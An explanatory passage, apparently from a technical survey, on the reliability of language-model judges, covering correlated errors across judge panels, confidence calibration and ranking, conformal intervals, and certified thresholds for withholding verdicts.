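The best judge matched or beat the panel every time. Kohli estimates that the majority vote of the nine judges would have been right on about 94% of the MNLI items if their errors had been independent.

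All nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI items, and about one in eleven of these unanimous verdicts was wrong. If their errors were independent, nine judges of this quality would almost never agree on a wrong answer. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, with 90.9% correct, compared with 63.1% for the majority verdict when any judge dissented. But the error rate is high if people treat unanimity as a reason to skip a check.

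Choosing judges from different families hardly helped. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.047 higher within families than between them, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.603), came from different families. A panel with the best judge from each of the seven families had 1.93 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. More sophisticated ways of combining their votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

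Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, but this can explain only part of the correlation between the judges' errors. Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so judges that shared a defensible reading would count as making the same mistake. But the panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, and fewer still on RewardBench, where the labels don't come from a vote.

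Judges can also all fail on the same question more often than their average correlation suggests. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 frontier models and found that all of them were wrong on about 3% of questions in each of two sets. That rate was far higher than a standard statistical model predicted from their average pairwise correlation, even with only one model per provider. No vote among the models could have produced the right answer to these questions.

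### Why panels can still look good

Kohli describes a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues, which found that panels of smaller, diverse models outperformed single large judges on six datasets. According to Kohli, the study compared panels with the average judge, and a panel can beat the average but still do worse than its best member.

A panel can fail to beat its best judge even when the judges' errors are independent. If three judges have accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70%, their average is 76.7%. Their majority is right 86.8% of the time, which is better than the average but worse than the best judge. Kohli's results are similar. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, and the panel beat that average by 4.5 points but only matched the best judge.

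A panel is therefore reasonable when there are too few labelled cases to tell which judge is best. It protects against choosing a particularly bad judge, and it can cancel out quirks that only one judge has. With enough labels to identify the best judge, the case for a simple majority vote is much weaker.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which made that option hard to outvote.

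Agreement within a jury can also reflect a shared bias. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to score diagnoses. Their scores were so close that the median had no clear advantage over the mean, yet the jury was consistently stricter than panels of human experts. The researchers could correct for this only because they had 300 expert scores to compare with the jury's.

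Choosing judges for their different errors works better than adding more of them. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that a panel of 32 provided only about two effective votes when scored against a single correct label. Li, Yu and Li then built panels of five and seven from the most accurate judges and replaced up to two members. Their measure of diversity rose by 25–56%, and accuracy rose by 0.1–1.1 points. The judges they removed ranked among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. A weaker judge can improve a panel if the stronger one it replaces mostly repeats other members' votes, though finding such swaps requires labels. Human errors may be more varied, since Kohli estimates that ten human annotators provide four to six effective votes.

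### A different kind of judge

Perhaps a judge that works differently would make different mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which choose among fixed answers and report probabilities without writing any reasoning. They compared these with fast, inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on nine sets of work that people had graded.

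The test took each decision model's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets with graded scales, 84 in all, and checked whether the three language models gave the same wrong answers. To account for general habits, such as grading too harshly, the baseline was how often each language model gave that wrong answer in other cases with the same criterion and correct label.

| Decision model | Same error | Expected if independent |
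|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

More expensive language models from the same three companies also repeated most of these errors. No jury that combined a decision model with the language models was significantly more accurate than its best member. The exception was a set of essays by language learners, where the language models repeated the Decider's confident errors no more often than the baseline predicted. They were still wrong on all the sampled cases, often by grading more harshly than the Decider.

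Some of these shared errors may reflect disputed labels. On the sets with several human raters, the raters disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. The judges may also differ less than their designs suggest. The Decider is a modified Qwen language model, and its training code uses an OpenAI model to label some of the data. Jev's training data are secret. The result shows that a different output format doesn't guarantee different errors, but a judge with a truly separate origin might still share fewer errors.

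### Counting shared contradictions

All of these measurements need correct labels, which people often lack when they most need an arbiter. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, offer a partial solution. They study false agreement, where two judges both accept the same false claim. If the judges' false accept rates are *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and the correlation between those errors is ρ, the rate of false agreement is

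$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two independent judges with false accept rates of 10% and 5% would both accept 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this to about 2.5%, five times as many. With rates of 40% and 30%, the same correlation raises it from 12% to about 19%. Correlation therefore matters most for accurate judges, because inaccurate ones will share many errors even if they are independent.

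Choosing judges from different model families may not reduce false agreement much. In tests on 15 open-weight models, correlation between the judges' errors accounted for about half of false agreement, and their individual error rates accounted for the rest. When Gorbett and colleagues used one method to read verdicts from the models' internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, false agreement rose slightly. If an arbiter from another family is less accurate, its extra errors could easily cancel out the benefit of making different ones.

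To find shared errors without labels, the researchers give each judge two opposite claims separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. Exactly one is true, so a judge that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two judges each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, whichever one that is. The share of claim pairs on which this happens is a lower bound on the rate of false agreement.

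Suppose two judges both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. In six of those pairs, they both accept the true claim as well, so the method detects a shared error. In the other four, at least one judge rejects the true claim. If both judges wrongly call 61 larger and deny that it is smaller, their answers are consistent and can't be distinguished from agreement on the truth without labels. Gorbett and colleagues call this a shared flip. The method therefore gives a lower bound of 6% for false agreement, when the real rate is 10%.

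After the researchers adjusted for models' tendency to answer "yes", the method detected 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the dataset. It detects less as judges become more consistent, so a low count doesn't show that two judges are independent.

The claims in each pair must also be exact opposites, and the original two claims about the averaging patch are not. If both claims in a pair are true, the method will record a shared error when two judges correctly accept both.

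## Estimating confidence in a verdict

Error rates describe a judge's verdicts as a group. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a particular verdict needs a confidence score for it, ideally the probability that it is right. Confidence scores can be good in two ways, and many judges produce scores that are good in only one.

### Calibration and ranking

A judge is well calibrated if its verdicts at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, its verdicts at 60% are right 60% of the time, and so on. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far it falls short. It sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, giving larger bins more weight:

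$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of verdicts in bin *b* and *n* is the total. Suppose an arbiter has ruled on ten disputed patches:

| Confidence | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 3 | 40% |

The gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, and each bin holds half the verdicts, so the ECE is 0.15. A perfectly calibrated judge would have an ECE of 0.

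AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking quality. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The arbiter has six right verdicts and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right verdict has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong verdict has higher confidence in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71. Perfect ranking gives 1, uninformative confidence gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means wrong verdicts tend to get higher confidence than right ones.

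If the arbiter had given all ten verdicts a confidence of 0.6, its ECE would be 0 and its AUROC 0.5. Its confidence would be accurate on average but wouldn't help anyone choose which verdicts to recheck. If it had given 0.99 to the six right verdicts and 0.98 to the four wrong ones, its AUROC would be 1 and its ECE about 0.39.

Poor calibration is much easier to repair than poor ranking. A common method, temperature scaling, divides a model's logits (the raw scores behind its word probabilities) by a constant chosen on labelled examples. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that the best constant for GPT-4o on a set of factual questions was 4.1, which left an ECE of 0.046 and an AUROC of 0.90. For a verdict with two options, dividing by 4.1 turns a confidence of 0.99 into about 0.75, and 0.90 into 0.63. The order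 stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change, and no rescaling of this kind can separate right verdicts from wrong ones that have the same score.

### What the methods cost

The table uses the settings from the studies discussed below. Every method also needs some labelled cases to test how well it works.

| Method | Source of the score | Model runs per verdict | Labels to set it up |
|---|---|---|---|
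| Token probability | Probability of the verdict word | 1 | None |
| Stated confidence | A number the judge writes | 1 or 2 | None |
| Self-verification | Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is right | 2 | None |
| Repeated samples | Share of runs that agree | 5 | None |
| Swapped order | Effect of reversing the answers | 2 | None |
| Simulated Annotators | Average over prompts that imitate different people | 5 | 25 |
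| Learned ranker | A small network reading many such prompts | Up to 155 | About 3,000 |
| VERDI | The judge's written checks | 1 | Hundreds |

### The probability of the verdict token

The cheapest score is the probability the model gave to the verdict it wrote. If ℓ<sub>v</sub> is the logit for verdict *v* and *v̂* is the verdict it chose, then

$$c = \frac{e^{\ell_{\hat v}}}{\sum_v e^{\ell_v}}$$

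If a judge model's logits are 5 for "correct" and 3 for "incorrect", a softmax over the two gives a confidence of 0.88 in "correct". Logits are unavailable for many commercial models. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not offer them for any Claude model as of March 2026, and that OpenAI hid them for its reasoning models whenever reasoning was switched on.

Token probabilities, where available, may be nearly identical for every verdict. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write an analysis and then a verdict in a fixed format. On three public tests, more than 99% of its verdict tokens had a probability above 0.999, and the AUROCs were 0.37, 0.52 and 0.51. The likely reason is that the analysis already implies the verdict, which makes the verdict token easy to predict whether or not the analysis is sound. GPT-4o had to answer immediately in the study by Kumaran and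 colleagues, which may be why its token probabilities ranked answers so well.

Qi and colleagues also ran three sizes of Qwen3.5 on two of the tests. In four of the six combinations, the average token probability was higher for wrong verdicts than for right ones, and all six AUROCs were below 0.5, from 0.325 to 0.494. Someone would need labels to find out that the scores were backwards before they could reverse them.

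### Asking the judge how sure it is

A judge can state its confidence in writing, a method that works with any model. The usual failure is overconfidence. In *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), models read a passage from a US court opinion that cited an earlier case, and had to identify that case's holding. In some questions the right holding was missing from the options, and the correct answer was "none of these". In a pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna chose a holding in 60% of the questions where none was right, and its stated confidence in those wrong choices averaged 0.91. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models.

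GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence scores were far too high, but they still ranked answers usefully. Discarding answers with a stated confidence below 0.90 cut the wrong choices to about the level that a decision model's veto achieved. Demir notes that finding the right cutoff takes labelled data.

Training can improve the calibration of a model's probabilities. Demir trained one copy of Qwen3-8B to reproduce the probabilities of the decision model Jev, and another on the correct answers. Training reduced the ECE from 0.504 to 0.025 for the first copy and 0.023 for the second. Although their calibration was similar, the copy trained on correct answers was more accurate (74.9% against 63.8%), and its probability for "none of these" was better at detecting a missing holding (an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.777).

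Self-verification puts the question differently. A second prompt shows the model its answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and takes the probability of "True" as the confidence:

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell_{\text{True}} - \ell_{\text{False}})}}$$

In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had five small open-weight models check their own answers to multiple-choice questions. On science questions, this raised the AUROC of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.555 to 0.886, meaning its confidence scores were much better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. However, its ECE worsened from 0.166 to 0.239, meaning the scores were less accurate as probabilities.

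On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, the same model improved only from 0.593 to 0.667. TinyLlama fell from 0.562 to 0.363, so its check favoured its wrong answers. The method is prone to this because a model that has learned a misconception will probably confirm it when asked again. Small changes in wording also moved a smaller Qwen model's score between 0.548 and 0.620.

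Part of the improvement on science questions came from a weak baseline, which averaged the log-probabilities of the words in each answer. Adding them up instead gave Qwen2.5-7B an AUROC of 0.753 on science and 0.742 on TruthfulQA without a second prompt. The two scoring rules sometimes choose different answers, so the comparison is not exact. Phalod didn't test judges of other models' work, where the results could be different.

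### Running the judge again

If the judge runs with some randomness, people can repeat the same case and count how often it reaches the same verdict. With *k* runs giving verdicts *v<sub>i</sub>* and a majority verdict *v̂*,

$$c = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[v_i = \hat v]$$

Five runs on a two-way verdict can produce only three scores, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so many verdicts get the same score. Qi and colleagues evaluated a five-sample method of this type on 500 cases from each of two tests and measured AUROCs of 0.652 and 0.582, which are modest results for five times the computation.

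Swapping the order of the answers tests for position bias, which repeating the same prompt can't reveal. Suppose the judge gives Model A's answer a 0.95 probability of being better when it comes first and 0.30 when it comes second. The average is 0.625, which is much less confident than the first run alone. Without token probabilities, the swap gives only two levels of confidence, depending on whether the verdict stays the same. A verdict based on the same misreading in both orders still passes the test.

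### Imitating different annotators

Simulated Annotators, a method by Jung, Brahman and Choi, asks how a range of people would have judged the case. It collects a few labelled comparisons from each of several human annotators. The judge then rules on the new case once per annotator, with that person's examples in the prompt, and the method averages the probabilities. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, write the score as

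$$C(x) = \max_i \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} P(r_i \mid x;\ \text{examples from annotator } j)$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is one of the two answers and *N* is the number of annotators. If five prompts give the first answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.66, and that is the confidence in the first answer.

This score should be higher when people with different tastes would agree. But Jin and colleagues found that when Llama3-8B judged chatbot conversations, verdicts with higher scores did not consistently match human preferences more often. This is a serious fault because the score is mainly used to set a cutoff.

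They therefore train a small neural network to produce the score. Its input is the list of probabilities the judge gives under every possible subset of each annotator's examples. Five annotators with five examples each have 5 × 31 = 155 such subsets, and by the paper's description the judge runs on all of them for each new case. Training uses pairs of cases, one (*i*) where the judge agreed with people and one (*j*) where it didn't. A pair counts as an error unless the first case scores higher by at least a margin γ:

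$$\text{error} = \mathbf{1}\left[C(s_i) < C(s_j) + \gamma\right]$$

Scores of 0.8 and 0.7 are in the right order, but with a margin of 0.2 they still count as an error, which pushes the network to separate the two kinds of case more clearly. Because a large margin may be impossible to meet on noisy data, the training adjusts it as it goes. These are the AUROCs with Mistral-7B as the judge:

| Method | AlpacaEval | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | TL;DR |
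|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.580 | 0.526 | 0.665 | 0.581 |
| Stated confidence | 0.563 | 0.523 | 0.650 | 0.580 |
| Simulated Annotators | 0.582 | 0.600 | 0.677 | 0.599 |
| Ranker, no margin | 0.618 | 0.615 | 0.703 | 0.608 |
| Ranker with margin | 0.667 | 0.681 | 0.713 | 0.641 |

The ranker did best everywhere, but it had about 3,000 extra training examples from the same dataset. Even then, on AlpacaEval, it would rank a wrong verdict above a right one about a third of the time. With the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the ranker reached 0.70 to 0.78.

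Jin and colleagues also prove a limit on how often the ranker will misorder new pairs. The proof assumes that the training pairs are independent, but in their experiments they made 5,000 pairs from roughly 3,000 examples, so many pairs must share an example. A bigger problem for an arbiter is that both methods predict agreement with human preferences, which may differ from the truth.

### Reading the judge's own checks

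VERDI takes its score from the reasoning the judge has already written. The judge must first split its work into checks: it lists the claims, compares each one with the evidence, and combines the results into a verdict. Qi and colleagues, who work at the job site Indeed, found that this alone raised accuracy by between 0.2 and 10 percentage points on four of the company's tests. VERDI then measures three things:

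- **Step-verdict alignment:** the share of the judge's intermediate conclusions that match its verdict.
- **Claim-level margin:** the share of claims on the majority side, so 1 means that all the claims came out the same way.
- **Evidence grounding:** the share of the text quoted by the judge that really appears in the source.

It adds four simple counts (the length of the analysis, hedging words, negations and quotations). A logistic regression fitted to labelled verdicts then combines all seven numbers, *x<sub>i</sub>*, into a confidence, using a learned weight *w<sub>i</sub>* for each and a constant *b*:

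$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_i w_i x_i)}}$$

Suppose the judge checks the averaging patch on a single number, a long list and an empty list. The patch works on the first two but crashes on the third, so the judge correctly rejects it. The margin is 2/3, but the alignment is only 1/3, because two of the three conclusions favour the patch. Low alignment is meant to indicate that a judge is contradicting itself, but here a single crash is enough to justify the verdict. The paper reports an alignment of 2/3 for an example with the same structure, although its own formula gives 1/3.

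The public tests ask whether a summary is consistent with a news article (SummEval), whether Wikipedia passages support a claim (FEVER), and whether biomedical abstracts do (SciFact). The AUROCs were:

| Judge | VERDI, SummEval | VERDI, FEVER | VERDI, SciFact | Token probability, SummEval | Token probability, FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.717 | 0.737 | 0.910 | 0.371 | 0.523 |
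| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.755 | 0.662 | 0.798 | Hidden | Hidden |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.681 | 0.699 | – | 0.373 | 0.494 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.654 | 0.648 | – | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.637 | 0.560 | – | 0.325 | 0.479 |

VERDI beat token probability wherever both were available, though some of the figures are unreliable. The AUROC for the largest Qwen model on FEVER is 0.560 ± 0.19, which is consistent with chance. On Indeed's internal test of detecting whether a text makes any claims about a job seeker, GPT-5.4-mini had an AUROC of 0.902, but it was right on 99.6% of the 471 cases, so the AUROC depends on about two errors.

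It is also unclear how much the structured signals contribute. On FEVER, counting negations alone gave GPT-4.1-mini an AUROC of 0.718, close to the full method's 0.737, while alignment alone scored 0.529. The negation count may partly reflect the verdict itself, since a judge that rejects a claim writes "not" more often. Weights fitted on Indeed's data did little better than chance on SummEval (0.517), so anyone adopting VERDI will probably need to refit it.

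VERDI mainly fails when a judge is wrong without contradicting itself. On FEVER, 59% of GPT-4.1-mini's errors had an alignment of at least 0.8. If the judge misreads the evidence at the start but reasons correctly from there, its written checks contain no sign of the error. VERDI also doesn't apply to direct comparisons between two answers, so an arbiter would have to check each side's claims separately.

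### Intervals for scores

When the verdict is a score, confidence can take the form of a range. Conformal prediction builds one from the judge's past errors. It needs a calibration set of *n* answers that people have scored, the judge's scores for them, and a tolerated miss rate α. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe the basic version:

1. For each calibration answer, compute the gap between the judge's score and the human one.
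2. Sort the gaps from smallest to largest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it *q*.
3. For a new answer that the judge scores *ŷ*, report the interval from *ŷ* − *q* to *ŷ* + *q*.

Take nine calibration answers and a tolerated miss rate of 10%. The position is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so *q* is the largest of the nine gaps, say 1.6 points. If the judge gives a new answer 3 out of 5, the interval runs from 1.4 to 4.6. The new answer's gap is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all ten, so it has at most a one-in-ten chance of being the largest and landing outside. In general, the method promises

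$$1 - \alpha \;\le\; P(\text{human score in the interval}) \;\le\; 1 - \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}$$

The lower bound holds whatever the judge's biases are, as long as the new answers come from the same source as the calibration answers. The upper bound also assumes that gaps don't tie. In the conformal literature, this probability is called the interval's "coverage", which is different from the share of cases on which a judge gives a verdict. The interval's coverage is an average over all answers, so the intervals can miss much more often on difficult answers and still meet the guarantee.

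The guarantee does not limit the interval's width. An interval from 1 to 5 on a five-point scale always contains the human score but is useless. Sheng and colleagues tested nine methods, most of which let the width vary from case to case, with the aim of containing the human score 90% of the time. For the factual consistency of summaries, one method's intervals were only 0.69 points wide with GPT-4o mini as the judge and contained the human score 90.9% of the time. On reasoning problems, the methods that reliably met the target often produced intervals 3 to 3.95 points wide, on a scale that spans 4. If a judge made large errors on the calibration data, its intervals must be wide to meet the guarantee.

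Some narrower intervals contained the human score much less often than the target rate. On one reasoning set, intervals averaging 1.86 points wide contained it only 68.9% of the time. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the small datasets, about 200 answers each, led to poor calibration. But the basic guarantee holds on average for any sample size, and these figures are averages over 30 random splits, so a shortfall this large suggests that the method as implemented didn't meet the guarantee's conditions. Rounding the intervals' endpoints to scores that people can give raised the figure to 78.9%.

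The midpoint of an interval can also replace the judge's score. When GPT-4o mini rated the fluency of summaries, this cut its mean squared error from 3.91 to 0.44. The rank correlation with human scores was 0.33, hardly better than the 0.32 from a simple weighted average of the judge's token probabilities. The midpoints corrected the judge's consistent error, as temperature scaling does, but added little information about which summaries were better.

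*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) combines the intervals of three judges. When the judges scored the coherence of summaries, the best-balanced method gave them separate interval widths of 2.62, 2.30 and 2.44 points, an average of 2.45. The combined interval had a width of 2.44, and its coverage was also close to the average of the three. Combining judges may protect against choosing the worst judge, but it didn't make the intervals more informative here.

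### Why agreement overstates confidence

Agreement between runs or models is good evidence only to the extent that they could have made different mistakes. If two judges are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and err independently, they agree on 68% of questions and are right on 94% of those (0.64 / 0.68). If their errors have a correlation of 0.391, the average Kohli measured, they agree on about 81% of questions but are right on only 87% of those. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every question and are right on 80%.

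Sampling one judge repeatedly is close to the worst way to estimate confidence from agreement, because the samples can share the same error. For example, if a judge is run five times on a piece of code and wrongly believes that an earlier line catches empty lists, all five runs may repeat the mistake and produce a confidence of 1. The score then measures how repeatable the verdict is rather than how likely it is to be correct.

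Different models can make the same mistake. On one of Demir's questions with no correct holding among the options, all six language models chose the same holding, so counting votes would have given a wrong answer full confidence. Accepting an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only when a decision model chose the same option cut wrong citations from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%, but in every remaining error both models had chosen the same wrong option. It is safer to measure, on labelled cases, how often verdicts at each level of agreement are right, and to report that figure as the confidence.

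### When an argument raises confidence

A judge's confidence after a debate depends on the debaters as well as the facts. Bayes' rule shows how much an argument should move it:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{argument} \mid \text{answer right})}{P(\text{argument} \mid \text{answer wrong})}$$

If a model can argue equally well for either answer, the likelihood ratio is 1, meaning its argument is equally likely whether the answer is right or wrong. A judge that can't find a flaw in the argument should therefore keep its original confidence. Suppose instead that the judge starts at 50% and moves to 80% for whichever answer a persuasive consultant defends. If the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, the judge will be 80% confident but right only half the time, which is no better than guessing.

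People behave in much this way. In the study by Carro and colleagues, questioning a single consultant raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

The argument a model judge reads can distort most of the scores described above at once. The token probability depends on all the text before the verdict, including the argument. The judge reads the same argument for every repeated sample, so the samples can agree for the same bad reason. A judge that follows the argument step by step will also have high step-verdict alignment. Quotations copied from the source will pass the grounding check even if they leave out the passage that matters.

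Kumaran and colleagues showed that a model's confidence can change without any new information. They adjusted the activations of Gemma 3 27B along a direction associated with high or low confidence while it answered factual questions. Moving from the strongest low-confidence setting to the strongest high-confidence one cut the share of questions it declined to answer from 66.5% to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. This is only indirect evidence about persuasion, because an argument affects a model through the text it reads rather than through direct changes to its activations.

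A judge calibrated on plain answers may be badly calibrated after a debate, and even if it is recalibrated, a more persuasive debater can make it miscalibrated again. Researchers can check for this by recording the judge's confidence before and after the arguments on cases with known answers. If confidence rises as much for wrong verdicts as for right ones, the increase is not evidence that a verdict is correct.

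## When to withhold a verdict

In selective evaluation, the judge rules only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and refers the remaining cases elsewhere. The right threshold depends on the harm mistakes cause and the resources reviews require.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose a wrong verdict on a disputed patch costs 10 hours of engineers' time and a human review costs 1. If the judge's verdict has probability *p* of being right, relying on it costs 10(1 − *p*) hours on average. Ruling is cheaper than review when

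$$10(1-p) < 1, \quad\text{or}\quad p > 0.9$$

If a wrong verdict wastes *w* hours and a review takes *r* hours, the judge should rule when *p*, the probability that its verdict is right, is above 1 − *r*/*w*. This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow derived for machines that read printed characters. It assumes that the reviewer is always right and that the judge is well calibrated. Suppose a wrong verdict wastes 10 hours and a review takes 1 hour. A judge that is 95% confident will rule, but if its verdicts at that confidence are right only 80% of the time, each one wastes 2 hours on average, twice the time a review takes.

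False accepts and false rejects rarely do equal harm. Suppose accepting a faulty patch wastes 20 hours, because the bug reaches users, and rejecting a good one wastes 4. Let *p* now be the probability that the patch is correct. On average, accepting wastes less time than a one-hour review when 20(1 − *p*) < 1, or *p* is above 0.95. Rejecting wastes less time than review when 4*p* < 1, or *p* is below 0.25. The judge should accept above the upper threshold, reject below the lower one and withhold its verdict in between. A person would therefore review a patch with either a 30% or an 85% chance of being correct.

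The middle band narrows as reviews take longer. If a review took 4 hours, it would never be worthwhile here, and the judge should accept any patch with *p* above 0.83.

### Trading coverage for fewer errors

A stricter threshold usually lowers the error rate among the verdicts the judge gives, but it also lowers coverage, the share of cases it rules on. The arbiter in the earlier calibration example ruled on ten patches, five at 0.9 confidence and five at 0.6. If it rules on all ten, 40% of its verdicts are wrong. If it rules only at 0.9, coverage falls to 50% and the error rate to 20%. No threshold lowers the error rate to 10%, because 0.9 is already the arbiter's highest confidence.

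How much coverage a judge loses depends on how well its confidence ranks its verdicts by how likely they are to be correct. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) measured this for several open-weight models on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people had compared in pairs. The two models below were about equally accurate when they judged every pair (74% and 77%).

| Tolerated error rate | Coverage, Qwen2.5-7B | Coverage, Llama-3.1-70B |
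|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| 10% | 24.6% | 54.3% |
| 15% | 55.6% | 79.0% |
| 20% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
| 25% | 99.1% | 100% |

At a tolerated error rate of 10%, the Llama model could rule on more than twice as many pairs, largely because its confidence better separated right verdicts from wrong ones.

The methods below all limit the average error rate, so they can let through verdicts that Chow's rule would send to a person. Suppose a judge has 80 verdicts that are each 99% likely to be right and 20 that are each 60% likely. If it gives all 100, about 8.8 will be wrong, which satisfies a 10% limit. But with the figures from the first example, giving each of the 20 doubtful verdicts would lose 4 hours on average, while a review would take 1, so Chow's rule would send all 20 to a person.

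### Certifying a threshold from labelled cases

Chow's rule needs reliable probabilities, which judges often lack. The alternative is to choose a confidence threshold, run the judge on labelled cases and count the errors among verdicts that meet the threshold.

A low count could be luck. If the true error rate above the threshold is 10%, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* verdicts is 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>. This first drops below 5% at *n* = 29. So 29 accepted verdicts without an error show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most 10%. If there are *k* errors, the requirement becomes

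$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,0.1^{i}\,0.9^{\,n-i} \le 0.05$$

The left side is the probability of seeing *k* or fewer errors if the true rate is 10%. This is the exact binomial, or Clopper–Pearson, bound.

| Errors found | Accepted verdicts needed | Chance that a judge with a 5% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% |

The last column shows why the minimum is rarely enough. A judge with half the permitted error rate would fail the 29-verdict test about three times in four, so passing good judges reliably takes many more labels. Only accepted verdicts count, so at 50% coverage, 29 of them take about 58 labelled cases. A stricter error limit of 5% requires 59 verdicts without an error, and a limit of 1% requires 299.

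### Why trying many thresholds needs a correction

The 95% confidence applies to one threshold chosen in advance. People usually try many and keep the one with the highest coverage, which makes it more likely that a threshold passes by luck. If someone tested 20 thresholds that all had a true error rate of 10%, each on separate data, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. Testing them all on the same cases makes the chance smaller, but it can still be well above 5%.

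The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% among the tests. With 20 thresholds, each gets 0.25%, and a threshold with no errors needs 57 accepted verdicts instead of 29.

Fixed-sequence testing can check several thresholds without a correction for multiple tests. It starts with a strict threshold, loosens it step by step in an order set beforehand, and stops at the first failure. The chance of certifying any bad threshold is at most 5%, because the first bad one in the sequence has at most a 5% chance of passing, and if it fails, testing stops before the later ones. The starting threshold has to let through enough verdicts to test, since even a perfect judge can't pass with only ten verdicts.

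### Trust or Escalate

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) used these two tools to build a system that compares pairs of answers. The user sets a tolerated disagreement rate α and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of labelled cases, the judge will agree with the human majority at least 1 − α of the time when it gives a verdict.

The system is a cascade, in which cheap judges rule on what they can and stronger judges handle the rest. In the main experiments, the order was Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo. It works as follows:

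1. Calibrate the first judge's threshold with fixed-sequence testing, using a failure probability of δ/3.
2. Remove the labelled cases on which that judge would rule, and calibrate the second judge on the rest, again with δ/3. Do the same for the third.
3. For a new case, ask the judges in order and stop at the first whose confidence passes its own threshold. If none does, withhold the verdict.

Each judge needs its own calibration because it receives the cases that were hard for earlier judges. The cascade's overall error rate is a weighted average of the three judges' error rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them. The three failure probabilities add up to δ.

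Jung and colleagues measured confidence with Simulated Annotators, the method that imitates several human annotators. They calibrated on 500 cases, set δ to 10% and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. These are the results for summaries of Reddit posts, with a target of 90% agreement:

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 rules on everything | 100% | 0% |
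| GPT-4 rules when its confidence is at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4 with the loosest threshold that had under 10% error on the labelled cases | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Certified cascade | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The third method used the same labels as the cascade but did not account for chance, and it missed the target in more than half of the runs. The cascade met the target about as often as guaranteed, with only slightly lower coverage. GPT-4 gave fewer than half of the cascade's verdicts.

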